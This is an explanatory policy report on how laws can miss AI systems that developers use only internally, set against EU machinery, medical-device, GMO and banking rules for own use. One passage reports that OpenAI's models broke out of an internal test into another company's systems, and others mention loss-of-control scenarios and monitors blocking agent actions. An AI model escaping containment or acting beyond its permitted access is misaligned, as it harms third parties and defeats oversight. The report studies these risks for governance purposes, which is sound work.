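# Regulating AI systems that developers deploy only inside their own organisations

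## What internal deployment is and why rules tied to sale can miss it

Internal deployment is the use of an artificial intelligence (AI) system for real work only inside the organisation that developed it. Frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general AI models, often use a new model internally for months before customers can use it. Some models never go on sale. Most product-safety rules begin to apply when a maker supplies a product to somebody else, so a model used only internally can do consequential work before these rules apply to it, and they may never apply.

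The usual definition of internal deployment comes from *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a paper written at the research organisation Apollo Research. It defines the term as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". The system includes the trained model and the instructions and databases around it. A model that anyone can buy can therefore be part of an internally deployed system if the company gives its own copy different instructions and wider permissions. An employee's use of the ordinary public version does not count as internal deployment.

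Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, uses the term "internal deployment" broadly. It covers a company's exclusive use of a system whether that use is temporary, as with OpenAI's GPT-4, which staff could use for six months before the public could, or lasts for the system's whole life.

Internal deployment follows development and testing. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) treats a system that is still being built as in development, and one that performs tasks and generates value for the company as deployed, even if no outsider ever uses it. External deployment gives customers, partners or the public access. OpenAI divides its own safety work similarly in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which has headings for research, where the company contains models in sealed-off computing environments; internal deployment, where it tests and closely monitors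 their behaviour; and external deployment, where misuse at scale becomes a concern.

Development and internal deployment are hardest to tell apart when a company uses one model to build the next. The same work is then both deployment of the old model and development of the new one, so the drafters of a rule that covers deployment but exempts development have to decide whether it applies to that work.

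### From office assistant to research agent

OpenAI's *Inside our in-house data agent* describes a tool at the modest end of the range. Employees ask it questions in Slack or other programs they already use, and it answers from the company's data. When one user asked how ChatGPT's weekly audience in October 2025 compared with the figure at a 2023 developer conference, it gave roughly 800 million against 100 million. Although OpenAI says the underlying data platform holds over 600 petabytes in 70,000 datasets and has more than 3,500 internal users, the typical failure of such a tool is a wrong number in an employee's slides.

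Agents go further, carrying out a whole task over many steps, opening files and running commands as they go. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, is nearly universal inside the company. In June 2026 the median employee in a legal role there generated 13 times as much AI output as in November 2025, and the median researcher more than 50 times as much. OpenAI also sells Codex, so these figures measure AI use within the company, which is broader than internal deployment in the strict sense.

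Pistillo's most extreme case is a future in which AI runs very large parts of a developer's workflow by itself. No frontier developer has reported reaching that point. Anthropic has tried to measure how close it is in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, using a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude did none of the measured research and development work with full autonomy in August 2026. It led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February, meaning that it completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. More than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between Claude and staff. Claude also supplied some of the ratings, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points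 out, which is a reason to trust the upward trend more than the exact share.

Companies have good commercial reasons to move along this range quickly and to do so internally. Stix and colleagues argue that AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour a frontier developer employs, so a company that automates their work gains a lead that helps it pull further ahead. They expect some developers to withhold their best systems from customers for that reason.

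### What a research agent can touch

A researcher might ask an agent to test whether a new way of filtering training data produces a better model. The agent would read the company's private code and records of earlier experiments, write the filter, and change the experimental code to use it. It would then start several small training runs on the company's chips, monitor them, restart any that crash, perhaps hand part of the analysis to other agents, and report the results. This example is invented, but it uses the permissions Kwon and Casper list: read access to proprietary code, write access to experimental code, the power to launch training runs, and connections to other AI systems. A customer's chatbot has none of these permissions on the developer's servers.

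People are still involved, to a degree that depends on the task. OpenAI said in the September instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026) that staff still set priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or release a system, and that very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning. In the preceding six months, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

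Kwon and Casper group the differences between internal and external systems into three categories. First, the safeguards differ. A public model is trained to refuse harmful requests and has content filters and usage limits, whereas staff often work with "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, because a model that refuses is less useful for research. Second, staff can have deeper access. Customers use a model through a metered and logged interface, but an employee with the right permissions may rewrite its standing instructions or connect it to new tools, and could make it cause harm on purpose or through a badly written prompt. Third, internal uses carry higher stakes, since companies can apply these systems to detailed data on user behaviour, to business strategy or to the design of the next model.

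Outsiders can't easily tell how far this holds at any one company. Kwon and Casper rely largely on executives' public statements and known practices, and a company with fewer safeguards may still have some. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI now monitors every internal use that involves tools. 凤凰网 reports that a real-time monitor at Anthropic blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026, or roughly 20,000 actions.

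### How much of the research agents now do

The fullest recent figures come from the November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI took tasks that its researchers had handed to coding agents, grouped them by how long each would take a person, and estimated how often the agents finished without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) sets out the results:

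| Tasks handed to agents | Earlier rate | Latest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | – | 79% (August to mid-October 2026) |
| Writing the code that runs and serves finished models | – | 25% (August to mid-October 2026) |

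The rise may be due to better agents, researchers learning which tasks to give them, or both, and OpenAI cautioned that its method cannot separate the two. The Rundown AI reports that agents' running time also grew elevenfold, to an average of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per researcher per day. Running time is a poor measure of the work's quality, and the same report includes interviews in which researchers complained of "AI slop" and weak research judgment.

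Finished tasks also don't translate directly into faster progress. In its September instalment, OpenAI wrote that agents were meaningfully accelerating its research, but that the overall pace would probably not keep up with its measures of activity. As agents take over some tasks, those that are hard to automate fill more of the researchers' time and become the bottleneck. Computing power is another limit. Agents also still needed significant human steering, especially on complex tasks.

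METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an outside estimate of the pace at Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Rundown AI, the assessment's central result was that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that AI assistance probably caused most of the acceleration, though it had no controlled experiment to prove this.

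The question of speed matters less to a regulator than to a forecaster. OpenAI estimates that agents already finish nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks they are given, without anyone stepping in.

### What sets off a legal duty

A legal duty needs a trigger, an event that makes a general rule binding on a particular firm at a particular time. In product law the usual trigger is supply to others. A company can build a hundred prototype kettles and use them itself, and the rules on kettles apply only once it supplies one to a shop or a buyer. This trigger makes sense because the buyer, unlike the maker, cannot take the kettle apart to see whether it is safe. The design has also settled by then, so there is something definite to assess, and a sale leaves traces that an authority can follow.

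EU law has two main terms for the event that triggers its rules. *Placing on the market* is the first supply of a product on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anybody pays. *Putting into service* is the first use of a product for its intended purpose, which can include *own use*, meaning use by the person or firm that made the product without supplying it to anyone else. According to the European Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules cited by Pistillo, putting into service extends the law beyond the moment of supply.

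Whether a rule covers an internal system can depend on its wording. Suppose a European developer gives a new model to its engineers in February and plans to sell it from August. If the rule is tied to placing on the market, the developer's duties start in August, or never start if it cancels the launch and keeps the model for itself. They can start in February if the rule also covers putting into service for own use. The EU AI Act uses both expressions, and how far they cover a laboratory's internal models is an open question.

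The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US federal bill introduced in September 2025, would have evaluators look for loss-of-control scenarios, in which an AI system escapes human direction. A research agent could escape human direction while still inside a laboratory, but on Kwon and Casper's reading, the bill's enforcement provisions apply only once a company releases a system externally.

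Kwon and Casper trace such results to assumptions that AI rules inherited from product law: that development ends before deployment begins, that risk comes from use outside the organisation, and that duties begin when a product enters the market. They find three gaps.

- **Unclear scope:** definitions of deployment and exemptions for research leave room to argue that an internal system falls outside the rules.
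- **One-off assessment:** the rules check a system at set moments, while a company can retrain, extend and reconnect an internal system continuously.
- **Lack of information:** a system without customers produces no user complaints or press coverage, and an authority can hardly demand documents about something it does not know exists.

Their evidence is a close reading of the federal bill, the EU AI Act and its code of practice, and new laws in California and New York. It shows where a system could escape the rules, but not that any system has. The texts may also cover more than they first appear to. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts, both passed and proposed, and concluded that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release.

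### The case for leaving internal use alone

Freedom of research is the oldest reason for not regulating internal deployment. Nobody can learn what a model does without running it, and requiring an official assessment before every trial would slow safety research along with other work. OpenAI makes a related point in its September report, that an automated researcher could also be an automated safety researcher. The argument is strong for experiments but much weaker for a system that writes a company's working code every day, even if that system is based in the research department.

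Another argument for exempting internal systems is that product law exists to protect people who cannot check what they buy, and an internal system has no such buyers. Its users are employees, and the company controls its surroundings, can switch it off and bears much of the harm from its own mistakes. This seems right for the data assistant, but it fails for an agent that can reach other people's computers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts how OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test in July 2026 and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Kwon and Casper add that internal systems can also affect the public more slowly, because the systems a company uses internally today shape the products it sells later.

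The most practical objection to disclosure is that it could expose trade secrets. A useful description of a research agent may reveal how a company trains its models, and a rival could copy the method. Anthropic gave METR deep access for its assessment, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could "accelerate other AI developers". A disclosure rule that revealed every laboratory's methods to its competitors might also harm the public by speeding up the work it was meant to oversee. But this objection concerns who should read the evidence, and METR had read it before Anthropic removed it from the published version.

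## How machinery law treats a machine that a firm builds for itself

A firm in the EU that builds a machine for its own production line has to assess, document and mark it before using it for real work, much as it would before selling it. This is the clearest own-use rule in EU product law. It covers equipment with moving parts, so an AI model on a server falls outside it. Engineers also understand the hazards of a machine far better than those of an AI research agent. But the rule has applied for years, and it shows how a duty can start without a sale and where that duty becomes hard to apply.

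### The self-builder as manufacturer

The newest version of the rule is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. Most of its duties fall on the "manufacturer". Under Article 3(18), a manufacturer can be a company that makes machinery, or has it made, and markets it under its own name or trademark. It can also be anyone who makes machinery and "puts those products into service for its own use". Putting into service means first use (Article 3(13)), so a firm that builds a machine and starts real work with it has a manufacturer's duties, even if nobody else ever receives the machine.

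The law that the Regulation replaces, the European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), already counted someone who made machinery "for his own use" as a manufacturer. The European Commission's *Guide to application of the Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC* (edition 2.3, 2024) explains that such a machine must comply before its first use, even though it never reaches the market. The same applies to a user who joins several bought machines into a line that works as one.

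The Directive also provided that if nobody fitted the definition of manufacturer, whoever put the machine into service took on the manufacturer's duties. This rule covered a firm that imported an unmarked machine for its own use. The Regulation's definition of manufacturer does not include it.

Neither law gives a specific reason for including self-builders. One of the Directive's introductory recitals even describes the aim as improving the safety of machinery "placed on the market". Two other recitals come closest to a reason, citing the social cost of machinery accidents, the role of safe design in reducing it, and the Member States' responsibility for protecting workers. A press that crushes a worker's hand does the same harm whether the employer bought it or built it. An exemption would also have rewarded firms for building cheaply in-house what they could have bought with proper guards,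 although that is an inference from how the rule works. The Commission adds that, among manufacturers in general, whoever controls the design is best placed to make the machine safe. When a firm builds a machine for itself, that firm controls the design.

The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and the Directive governs until then. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), from the European machine-tool association, asked the Commission to postpone the cybersecurity requirements because the standards that firms need were not due until late 2026. The consolidated text of 29 May 2026 kept the January date, and RISE's *How the EU Machinery Regulation will affect your business*, a webinar notice from a Swedish research institute, gives the same date. When a firm builds a machine for itself, the date of first use determines which law applies. A machine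 first used on 15 January 2027 comes under the Directive, and one first used on 1 February comes under the Regulation, even if the firm finished building both before Christmas.

### Building a robotic cell

Suppose a factory wants a robot to load metal castings into a milling machine it already owns. It buys a robot arm, a gripper, a conveyor and some fencing, connects them to the milling machine, and writes the control software. The result is a robotic cell, a small enclosed area in which the robot and the other machines work together.

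The Commission explains that the arm on its own usually counts as *partly completed machinery*, because it has no particular job until someone builds it into something. Its maker supplies assembly instructions and a declaration of which safety requirements the arm already meets. The factory decides what the arm will do and what surrounds it, so the factory counts as the manufacturer of the cell, even though it bought nearly every part.

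The firm's first duty under the Regulation is a risk assessment. Its engineers set the limits of the robot cell, including any misuse they can reasonably foresee, such as an operator climbing in to free a jammed casting. They list the hazards: the arm could strike someone, the gripper could drop its load, or the cell could restart with a technician inside. They estimate how severe and how likely each injury would be and decide which risks to reduce. Annex III sets the order in which they must do this. They must first try to design a hazard out, for example with a gripper that keeps its hold when the power fails. Where they can't, they add protection, such as a gate that stops the arm when it opens. Finally, they use warnings and training to address any remaining risk.

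The assessment also determines which *essential health and safety requirements* apply. These are binding but fairly general safety rules in Annex III, and most apply only if the machine has the relevant hazard. A factory can choose how to meet them. If it follows a harmonised standard, a detailed technical specification that the EU has formally referenced, it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Some requirements are new. For example, machines will have to identify the software they need to run safely and keep evidence of every intervention in it, including authorised ones, according to *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta*, an article in the Spanish trade publication Interempresas.

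The factory then has to compile a technical file and complete a *conformity assessment*, the procedure for showing that the machine meets the requirements. Depending on the type of machine, either the factory or a *notified body* carries out the assessment. A notified body is an outside organisation that a Member State has approved for the work.

| Type of machine | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| In neither part of Annex I, such as an ordinary robotic cell | The manufacturer |
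| In Annex I, Part B, such as many hand-loaded metal presses | The manufacturer, if it followed specific standards that cover all the relevant requirements; otherwise a notified body |
| In Annex I, Part A, such as machinery with self-evolving machine-learning systems that ensure safety functions | A notified body, which for such machinery assesses only those systems |

The factory can therefore assess this cell itself. But if the arm's safe speed depends on a camera system that keeps learning to recognise people, a notified body must examine that system. A firm that builds a machine for its own use has the same choice of procedures as a company that sells machines, so in-house use does not affect whether outside assessment is required.

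If the assessment succeeds, the factory signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the cell's compliance. It marks the cell with the CE marking, the factory's name and address, the year of construction and an identifier such as a model name. It also writes instructions that its operators can understand. The form of the declaration may change under Omnibus IV, a package of amendments on digital paperwork and technical specifications. According to CEMA (2026), the European agricultural machinery association, the proposal would have made electronic declarations mandatory for machinery in January 2027, while other sectors got two years to adapt. National representatives confirmed a compromise text in June 2026 (Council of the EU, *Omnibus IV*, 2026).

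The factory may put the cell to work only after completing these steps. It can run the cell earlier to test it, but according to the Commission's guide, the testing must be short, the manufacturer must have full control of the machine and the people taking part, and the firm must not use the tests to produce goods before the paperwork is ready. The employer's separate duties for work equipment already apply during testing.

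### What changes when there is no buyer

No article of the Regulation exempts a self-builder from a manufacturer's duties, but some of those duties require no action when nobody buys the machine. The factory has no customer who could request paper instructions, no distributor to warn about complaints, and no firms to name as recipients of the machine. The duty to keep series production consistent doesn't arise for a single cell, though it would if the factory built twenty identical ones. Recall and withdrawal lose their usual meaning, since the Regulation defines recall as getting a product back from a user and withdrawal as stopping one in the supply chain.

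The safety duties still apply almost in full when a factory builds a cell for its own use. The factory must keep the technical file and the declaration for at least ten years after first use. If it has reason to believe that the cell does not comply, it must correct the problem immediately, and if there is also a risk to people, it must tell the authorities in the country where it put the cell into service. Because there is no buyer for the declaration and the file to reassure, their main outside reader is an inspector, and an inspection may never happen.

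Machinery law addresses the trade-secret objection by limiting who reads the file. The file stays at the factory unless an authority asks for it. An authority can also demand source code or programming logic in the file, but only if it gives reasons and needs the material to check that the machine meets the safety requirements. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential unless disclosure is in the public interest.

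### New software a year later

A year after the cell is first used, the engineers install software that lets an operator load castings by hand while the arm is moving. They hadn't planned this when they built the cell. The operator now stands within reach of the arm, so the cell needs a scanner that detects people, and the engineers have to reprogram the safety controls to respond to its signal.

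This is a *substantial modification* under Article 3(16) of the Regulation, which covers both physical and digital changes. The change must come after the machine has reached the market or entered service, the manufacturer must not have foreseen or planned it, and it must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. The added danger must also require either a new guard or protective device that forces a change to the existing safety control system, as the scanner does, or an extra measure to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

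Many software updates will not meet this test. Changing the order in which the arm picks up castings creates no hazard. A faster arm is more dangerous, but if the existing fence can still contain a flung casting, the update is not a substantial modification. Under the article's wording, the same is true if the factory has to put up a taller fixed fence that is not connected to the safety controls. If the faster arm could tip over and the factory has to anchor it more firmly, the second remedy applies and the factory has to assess the cell again.

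The Commission's 2021 proposal set a lower threshold. An unforeseen change was substantial if the machine's compliance with the safety requirements "may be affected" (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2021)202*). The faster arm would probably have met that test. The final version is easier for firms to apply, but it lets them make a machine somewhat more dangerous without a new conformity assessment. It is still clearer than the old Directive, under which the Commission wrote that it could not give precise criteria for when a rebuilt machine became a new one, and advised firms in doubt to ask their national authorities.

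Whoever carries out a substantial modification counts as the manufacturer and must repeat the procedure. The factory is the manufacturer if its own engineers write and install the software. If it hires an outside robotics firm to make the change, the duties fall on that firm, which must declare conformity on its sole responsibility. The duties can be limited to the affected machine if the risk assessment shows that the rest of the line is as safe as before. A private person who modifies a machine for personal use is exempt, but a company is not. FME's *Transformation of machinery* (2024), a brochure from the Dutch technology industry's association, stresses thorough documentation and risk assessment when a firm alters a machine. This matters because the firm has to show later why it treated a change as minor.

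The words "foreseen or planned" are a weak point when the maker and user are the same firm. A factory could describe a wide range of future updates in its original file and then treat each one as planned. It would still have to assess the hazards of those updates before the machine's first use, but for an ordinary cell, no outsider has to check that assessment.

Official advice on such cases is still in preparation. According to the minutes of a November 2025 expert group meeting (European Commission, 2025), the Netherlands was likely to lead the drafting on substantial modification, and the Commission confirmed that its new guide would clarify the Regulation without adding binding rules. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety consultancy, expects the complete guide in the fourth quarter of 2026 and says the chapters available so far, dated 18 October, are drafts covering selected safety requirements.

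### The exemption for laboratory machines

The Regulation does not apply to machinery "specially designed and constructed for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories" (Article 2(2)(m)). The Directive contained an identically worded exemption. According to the Commission, legislators thought it unreasonable to put equipment built for a particular research project through the full procedure.

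Suppose the factory's research department builds a second cell in February to test whether a robot can sort castings by touch. The project ends in August. In September the production line falls behind, and the night shift starts using the prototype to sort real castings. The factory avoids the duties only if the cell meets every condition of the exemption.

The prototype qualifies as "specially designed" at the start, because the researchers built it to answer one question. A standard catalogue cell would not qualify just because someone installed it in a research department. A cell that the factory always meant to move to the production line would be a doubtful case, since research was only part of its purpose. The work must also be research, and the Commission says that machines laboratories use for other purposes, such as testing, do not qualify.

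The Commission sets no fixed time limit for "temporary" use. The exemption covers equipment that a firm builds for a specific research project and will stop using when that project ends. Equipment for a three-year project could therefore qualify, but a permanent test bench for general research would not. The prototype meets this condition until August. If the department keeps it afterwards for whatever experiments come up, it becomes general equipment and no longer meets the condition.

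Neither the Regulation nor the guide defines "laboratories". A separate research workshop with its own staff would fit an ordinary reading of the word. A fenced corner of the production hall is harder to defend as a laboratory, especially if production workers operate the machine. Moving the prototype next to the line would weaken the factory's case, but keeping it in the workshop would not be enough if the night shift used it for production.

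The better view is that the exemption has ended. On the Commission's reading, it depends on the equipment going out of use when the project ends, and this machine stayed in use. Sorting castings for customers is also a new intended purpose, so the first night shift looks like the moment the machine was put into service, and the factory should have completed its risk assessment, file and declaration before then. The factory's one serious remaining argument is that the exemption depends on what a machine was designed for, and the prototype's design did not change in September, so it stays exempt whatever the firm later does with it. A court could agree, because the Commission's guide is not binding and does not discuss a prototype that is later used in production.

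This kind of drift is easy to miss because nobody has to make a formal decision. It could happen just as easily to an AI agent that researchers build for one experiment and colleagues then start to rely on, though the AI Act's research exemption has its own wording.

### How authorities find a machine that nobody sold

The Regulation does not require a firm to register a machine or to tell anyone that it has put one into service. A self-built cell also does not appear in shops, catalogues or customs records. Unless the firm reports a dangerous defect, the authority has to find out about the cell some other way.

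Complaints and accident reports are the most obvious ways for authorities to learn of self-built machines. The Commission's guide requires national authorities to have systems for acting on both, and to survey particular types of machinery. In some countries the workplace-safety authority shares the job of supervising products, so an inspector who visits a factory for another reason may notice a cell without a CE marking. Authorities can also trace the parts that a factory bought. Under Article 19 of the Regulation, a robot maker must tell an authority, on request, which manufacturers it has supplied, and these include self-builders, who are legally manufacturers. An authority that requested such a list could use it to find factories that build their own cells.

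Once an authority knows about the cell, it can use its ordinary powers to check it. The Commission confirms that officials may examine self-built machinery after its first use. They can begin with quick checks of the marking, the declaration and the instructions. If they doubt that the cell is safe, they can request the relevant parts of the technical file, giving the reason for their doubt. If the firm fails to produce the file, that is itself a ground for suspicion. Officials can also enter the premises where this is justified. Inspectors of a used machine normally have to work out which faults came from the maker and which from the user's later changes, but with a self-built cell the same firm usually answers for both.

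Authorities can act on what a check finds even though there is no product to withdraw from the market. They can demand correction of a missing marking or an incomplete file without proving that the machine is dangerous. If the machine puts workers at serious risk, the workplace-safety authority can forbid its use. Member States also set penalties, which may be criminal for serious infringements.

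There is little evidence on whether firms that build machines for themselves comply. The Commission's guide explains their duties in detail, but its chapters on own use and market supervision give no compliance rate for them, and it says that authorities cannot examine every product. The accident data that the Regulation requires is unlikely to fill the gap. Member States must report to the Commission every five years on accidents, near misses and safety defects, but they report by category of machine and need not separate machines that firms built for themselves. An ordinary robotic cell falls outside the listed categories, so a Member State has to report on such cells only if their absence from the list is a cause for concern there.

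## What hospitals, gene laboratories and banks show about supervising own use

Machinery law relies on a firm to assess its own machine and on an inspector to come across it later. Three other regimes cover things that organisations make for themselves, and they differ a good deal in how much they leave to the maker. A hospital in the EU can make its own medical devices without outside certification if it meets certain conditions. A laboratory that genetically modifies micro-organisms must notify an authority before it starts, and for dangerous work it must wait for consent. A bank needs its supervisor's permission before using its own risk model to calculate the capital it must hold. None of these duties depends on a sale, and they mostly protect patients, neighbours and depositors rather than buyers.

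### Medical devices that a hospital makes for itself

Software counts as a medical device under the European Union's Medical Devices Regulation (2017/745) if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis. A children's hospital might write a program that marks likely bleeding on newborns' brain scans, because the programs on sale work well only for adults. It would install the program on its own computers and give no copies to anyone else.

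Going by the definitions alone, the hospital could argue that the Regulation does not apply. A manufacturer is someone who makes a device and markets it under their own name, and putting into service means making a device available to its final user "on the Union market". Neither definition mentions own use, although machinery law does. Article 5(4) closes this gap by stating that devices that health institutions make and use "shall be considered as having been put into service".

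Article 5(5) then removes most of the duties that would normally follow. The program must still meet the relevant safety and performance requirements in Annex I, but the hospital needs no notified body, CE marking or registration. In exchange, it has to meet these conditions:

- It does not transfer the device to another legal entity.
- It makes and uses the device under an appropriate quality management system.
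- It records why no equivalent device on the market can meet the needs of its patient group, or meet them well enough.
- It documents the design, manufacture and performance in enough detail for an authority to check them, and makes every device according to that documentation.
- It publishes a declaration that identifies the hospital and the device, and gives reasons for any safety requirement the device does not fully meet.
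- It reviews experience from clinical use and corrects faults.
- It gives the authority information about the device on request, including its reasons for making, modifying and using it.

Nobody outside the hospital has to approve the program before staff use it. However, national authorities can inspect the hospital, and a Member State can demand further information or restrict a type of device. Authorities can also learn that the device exists from the hospital's public declaration, and machinery law has no equivalent for self-built machines. The declaration helps only modestly, because the Regulation doesn't specify where the hospital must publish it.

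Unlike machinery law, Article 5(5) has no test for a substantial modification. After an update, the program must still meet the safety requirements and match its documentation, and the hospital must be able to justify the change if the authority asks. Weekly updates would create a lot of paperwork, but the hospital would not have to wait before using each new version.

The exemption covers only organisations whose primary purpose is patient care or public health, and it excludes devices made on an industrial scale, a term the Regulation does not define. Article 6(2) covers businesses that keep a device and sell only what it produces. For example, if a company runs a scan-reading program on its own servers and sells diagnoses online to people in the EU, the program must comply with the Regulation, even though customers never receive the program itself.

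The Regulation is weaker on accidents. It defines an incident as a fault in a device "made available on the market", and Article 5(5) exempts hospitals that make their own devices from the manufacturer's reporting duties. If the hospital's program misses a bleed, the hospital must correct the fault, but the Regulation does not require it to report the case unless the authority asks or the Member State has imposed its own reporting duty.

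Regulation 2017/746, which covers tests on samples such as blood and tissue, has a similar exemption. A European Commission proposal of December 2025 to simplify the device rules would loosen both. A hospital could pass a device to another health institution if patient safety or public health justified it. It could also keep making and using a device for up to ten years after learning that an adequate one was on the market. For diagnostic tests, the proposal would drop the condition about equivalent products and extend the exemption to certain laboratories that make tests solely for clinical trials. These changes are not yet law. According to the Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), national governments were still working towards a common position in June 2026, and the Parliament aimed to vote on its own in early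 2027.

### The American dispute over laboratory-developed tests

The United States tried and failed to bring in-house laboratory tests under its device rules. A laboratory-developed test is one that a single laboratory creates and uses. The laboratory receives a patient's sample and sends back a result, but does not sell the test. According to the trade news site MedTech Dive, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, spent decades trying to extend its oversight to these tests.

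In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule that added the words "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory" to its definition of in vitro diagnostic products (Gonzalez, 2025, *Ten Words We Won’t Miss*). The addition would have put laboratory-developed tests under the same framework as tests that companies sell in kits.

Laboratory groups sued, and on 31 March 2025 a federal district court in Texas vacated (cancelled) the rule. The court found that the FDA had exceeded its authority, according to *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025), a notice from AABB, an association for transfusion medicine. The court reasoned that a laboratory running its own test provides a professional service, while Congress had given the FDA power over devices as goods. AABB had opposed the rule, arguing that it could burden laboratories financially, stifle innovation and compromise patient care.

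The FDA did not appeal, and its *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (September 2025) restored the earlier definition. Laboratories still need certification under a separate federal law, but the FDA is no longer trying to regulate all their in-house tests as devices.

The judgment settled who had the power to check these tests but did not decide whether they are safe enough. The FDA had tried to regulate own use by rewording its own regulation, whereas the EU's legislators wrote own use into the law itself. This matters for AI because an American agency could lose in the same way if it stretched a word such as "product" to cover a model on a developer's own servers. The developer would have a stronger argument than the laboratories had that it supplied no goods, because it would not have supplied a service either.

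### Work that is meant to stay in the laboratory

The European Union's *Directive 2009/41/EC* (2009) regulates the use of genetically modified micro-organisms rather than products. It governs "contained use", which means modifying, growing, storing, moving, destroying or otherwise using these organisms behind measures that limit their contact with people and the environment. Its introductory recitals give two reasons for regulating work inside a closed laboratory. Organisms that escape can reproduce and spread across borders, and the nature and scale of the risks "are not yet fully known".

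Duties fall on the "user", the person or organisation responsible for the work. Creating a genetically modified organism is already contained use, so the duties apply whether or not the user counts as a manufacturer and whether or not research has turned into deployment.

A laboratory must notify the authority before it uses its premises for this work for the first time. It gives the address, the kind of work, and the names and training of the people responsible for safety. It also has to assess the risks of each project. Its scientists look at the organism they start from, the genetic material they insert and the organism that results, then judge how severe and how likely any harm would be. The result is one of four classes, which determines how long the laboratory has to wait:

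| Class | Risk | Before the work starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | The laboratory notifies its premises once and keeps a record of each assessment |
| 2 | Low | It notifies the project. It can start at once if it has already notified the premises for class 2 or higher and met any consent requirements; otherwise it can start after 45 days unless the authority objects |
| 3 and 4 | Moderate and high | It waits for written consent. The authority has 45 days if the premises already have clearance for that class of work, and 90 days in other cases |

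If the right class is in doubt, the laboratory must apply the stricter protection unless the authority agrees that the evidence supports less. The class also sets the minimum physical barriers. A class 1 laboratory does not have to restrict access, while at class 4, staff enter through an airlock, change all their clothing and shower on the way out, and filters clean the air entering and leaving.

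For classes 3 and 4, the authority receives the full risk assessment, a description of the installation and the measures for preventing accidents. It must check the assessment and the proposed class, and it can impose conditions, set a time limit or halt the work. The 45-day and 90-day periods pause while it waits for information it has requested. Member States must also organise inspections.

A laboratory can ask the authority to keep commercially sensitive details confidential, but it has to justify the request, and the authority decides. Some facts can never be confidential: the general characteristics of the organisms, who is working with them and where, the class, the containment measures, and the foreseeable harmful effects.

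Laboratory work must not begin without an emergency plan if a failure of containment could seriously endanger people outside or the environment. The authority must ensure that any outside bodies that an accident could affect are told about the plan without having to ask, and that this information is also available to the public. The laboratory must report any accident immediately.

A laboratory must tell the authority as soon as possible and amend its notification if it changes its work in a way that could significantly affect the risk, or if it learns something new about the danger. The Directive does not require a new waiting period for every such change, but work that moves up to class 3 or 4 needs consent before it can go ahead.

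Research has no general exemption. The Directive excludes certain techniques, such as some forms of mutagenesis, and organisms on a list of types proven safe, although that list was empty when the Directive appeared. Member States can go further, and *Contained use of GMOs*, from Ireland's EPA, explains that Irish rules also cover modified plants and animals.

### Banks' models of their own risk

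Banks must hold capital, which is money from their owners that can absorb losses. The amount depends on the bank's *risk-weighted assets*, which are its loans and other assets, each multiplied by a weight for how risky it is. A bank can use standard weights or, with permission, calculate its own with an internal model.

Supervisors do not leave a bank's risk model to the bank, because the bank saves money whenever the model underestimates a risk, and others may bear part of the loss if the bank fails. In an invented example, a bank with €10 billion of mortgages must hold capital equal to 8% of its risk-weighted assets. If the standard weight is 40%, it has €4 billion of risk-weighted assets and needs €320 million of capital. If its own model produces a weight of 25%, it needs only €200 million.

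The European Central Bank, which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, must therefore approve an internal model before a bank can use it for this purpose. After approval, the ECB continues to monitor the model and carries out on-site investigations (ECB, 2026). A bank that uses the standard weights does not need approval, and the ECB encourages banks to switch to them where a model covers a small portfolio or is based on little representative data.

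Banking supervision provides unusually good evidence of what inspections find. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) describes 200 on-site investigations that supervisors carried out at 65 banks between 2016 and 2021. The supervisors recorded more than 5,800 deficiencies, about 30% of them of high severity. The ECB concluded that banks could keep using their models, but 74% of its 253 resulting decisions included at least one restriction or adjustment. It estimated that these measures and the approved model changes would raise the risk-weighted assets covered by the models under review by 12%, or about €275 billion.

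Banks were already using these models to set their capital, so initial approval had not been enough to keep the models sound. But some findings reflected unclear rules or differences in how countries had interpreted them, and others concerned requirements still in draft. For credit risk, supervisors chose the most important models, which may not be typical of the rest. The review measured defects and their effect on capital, but it could not measure how many bank failures the corrections would prevent.

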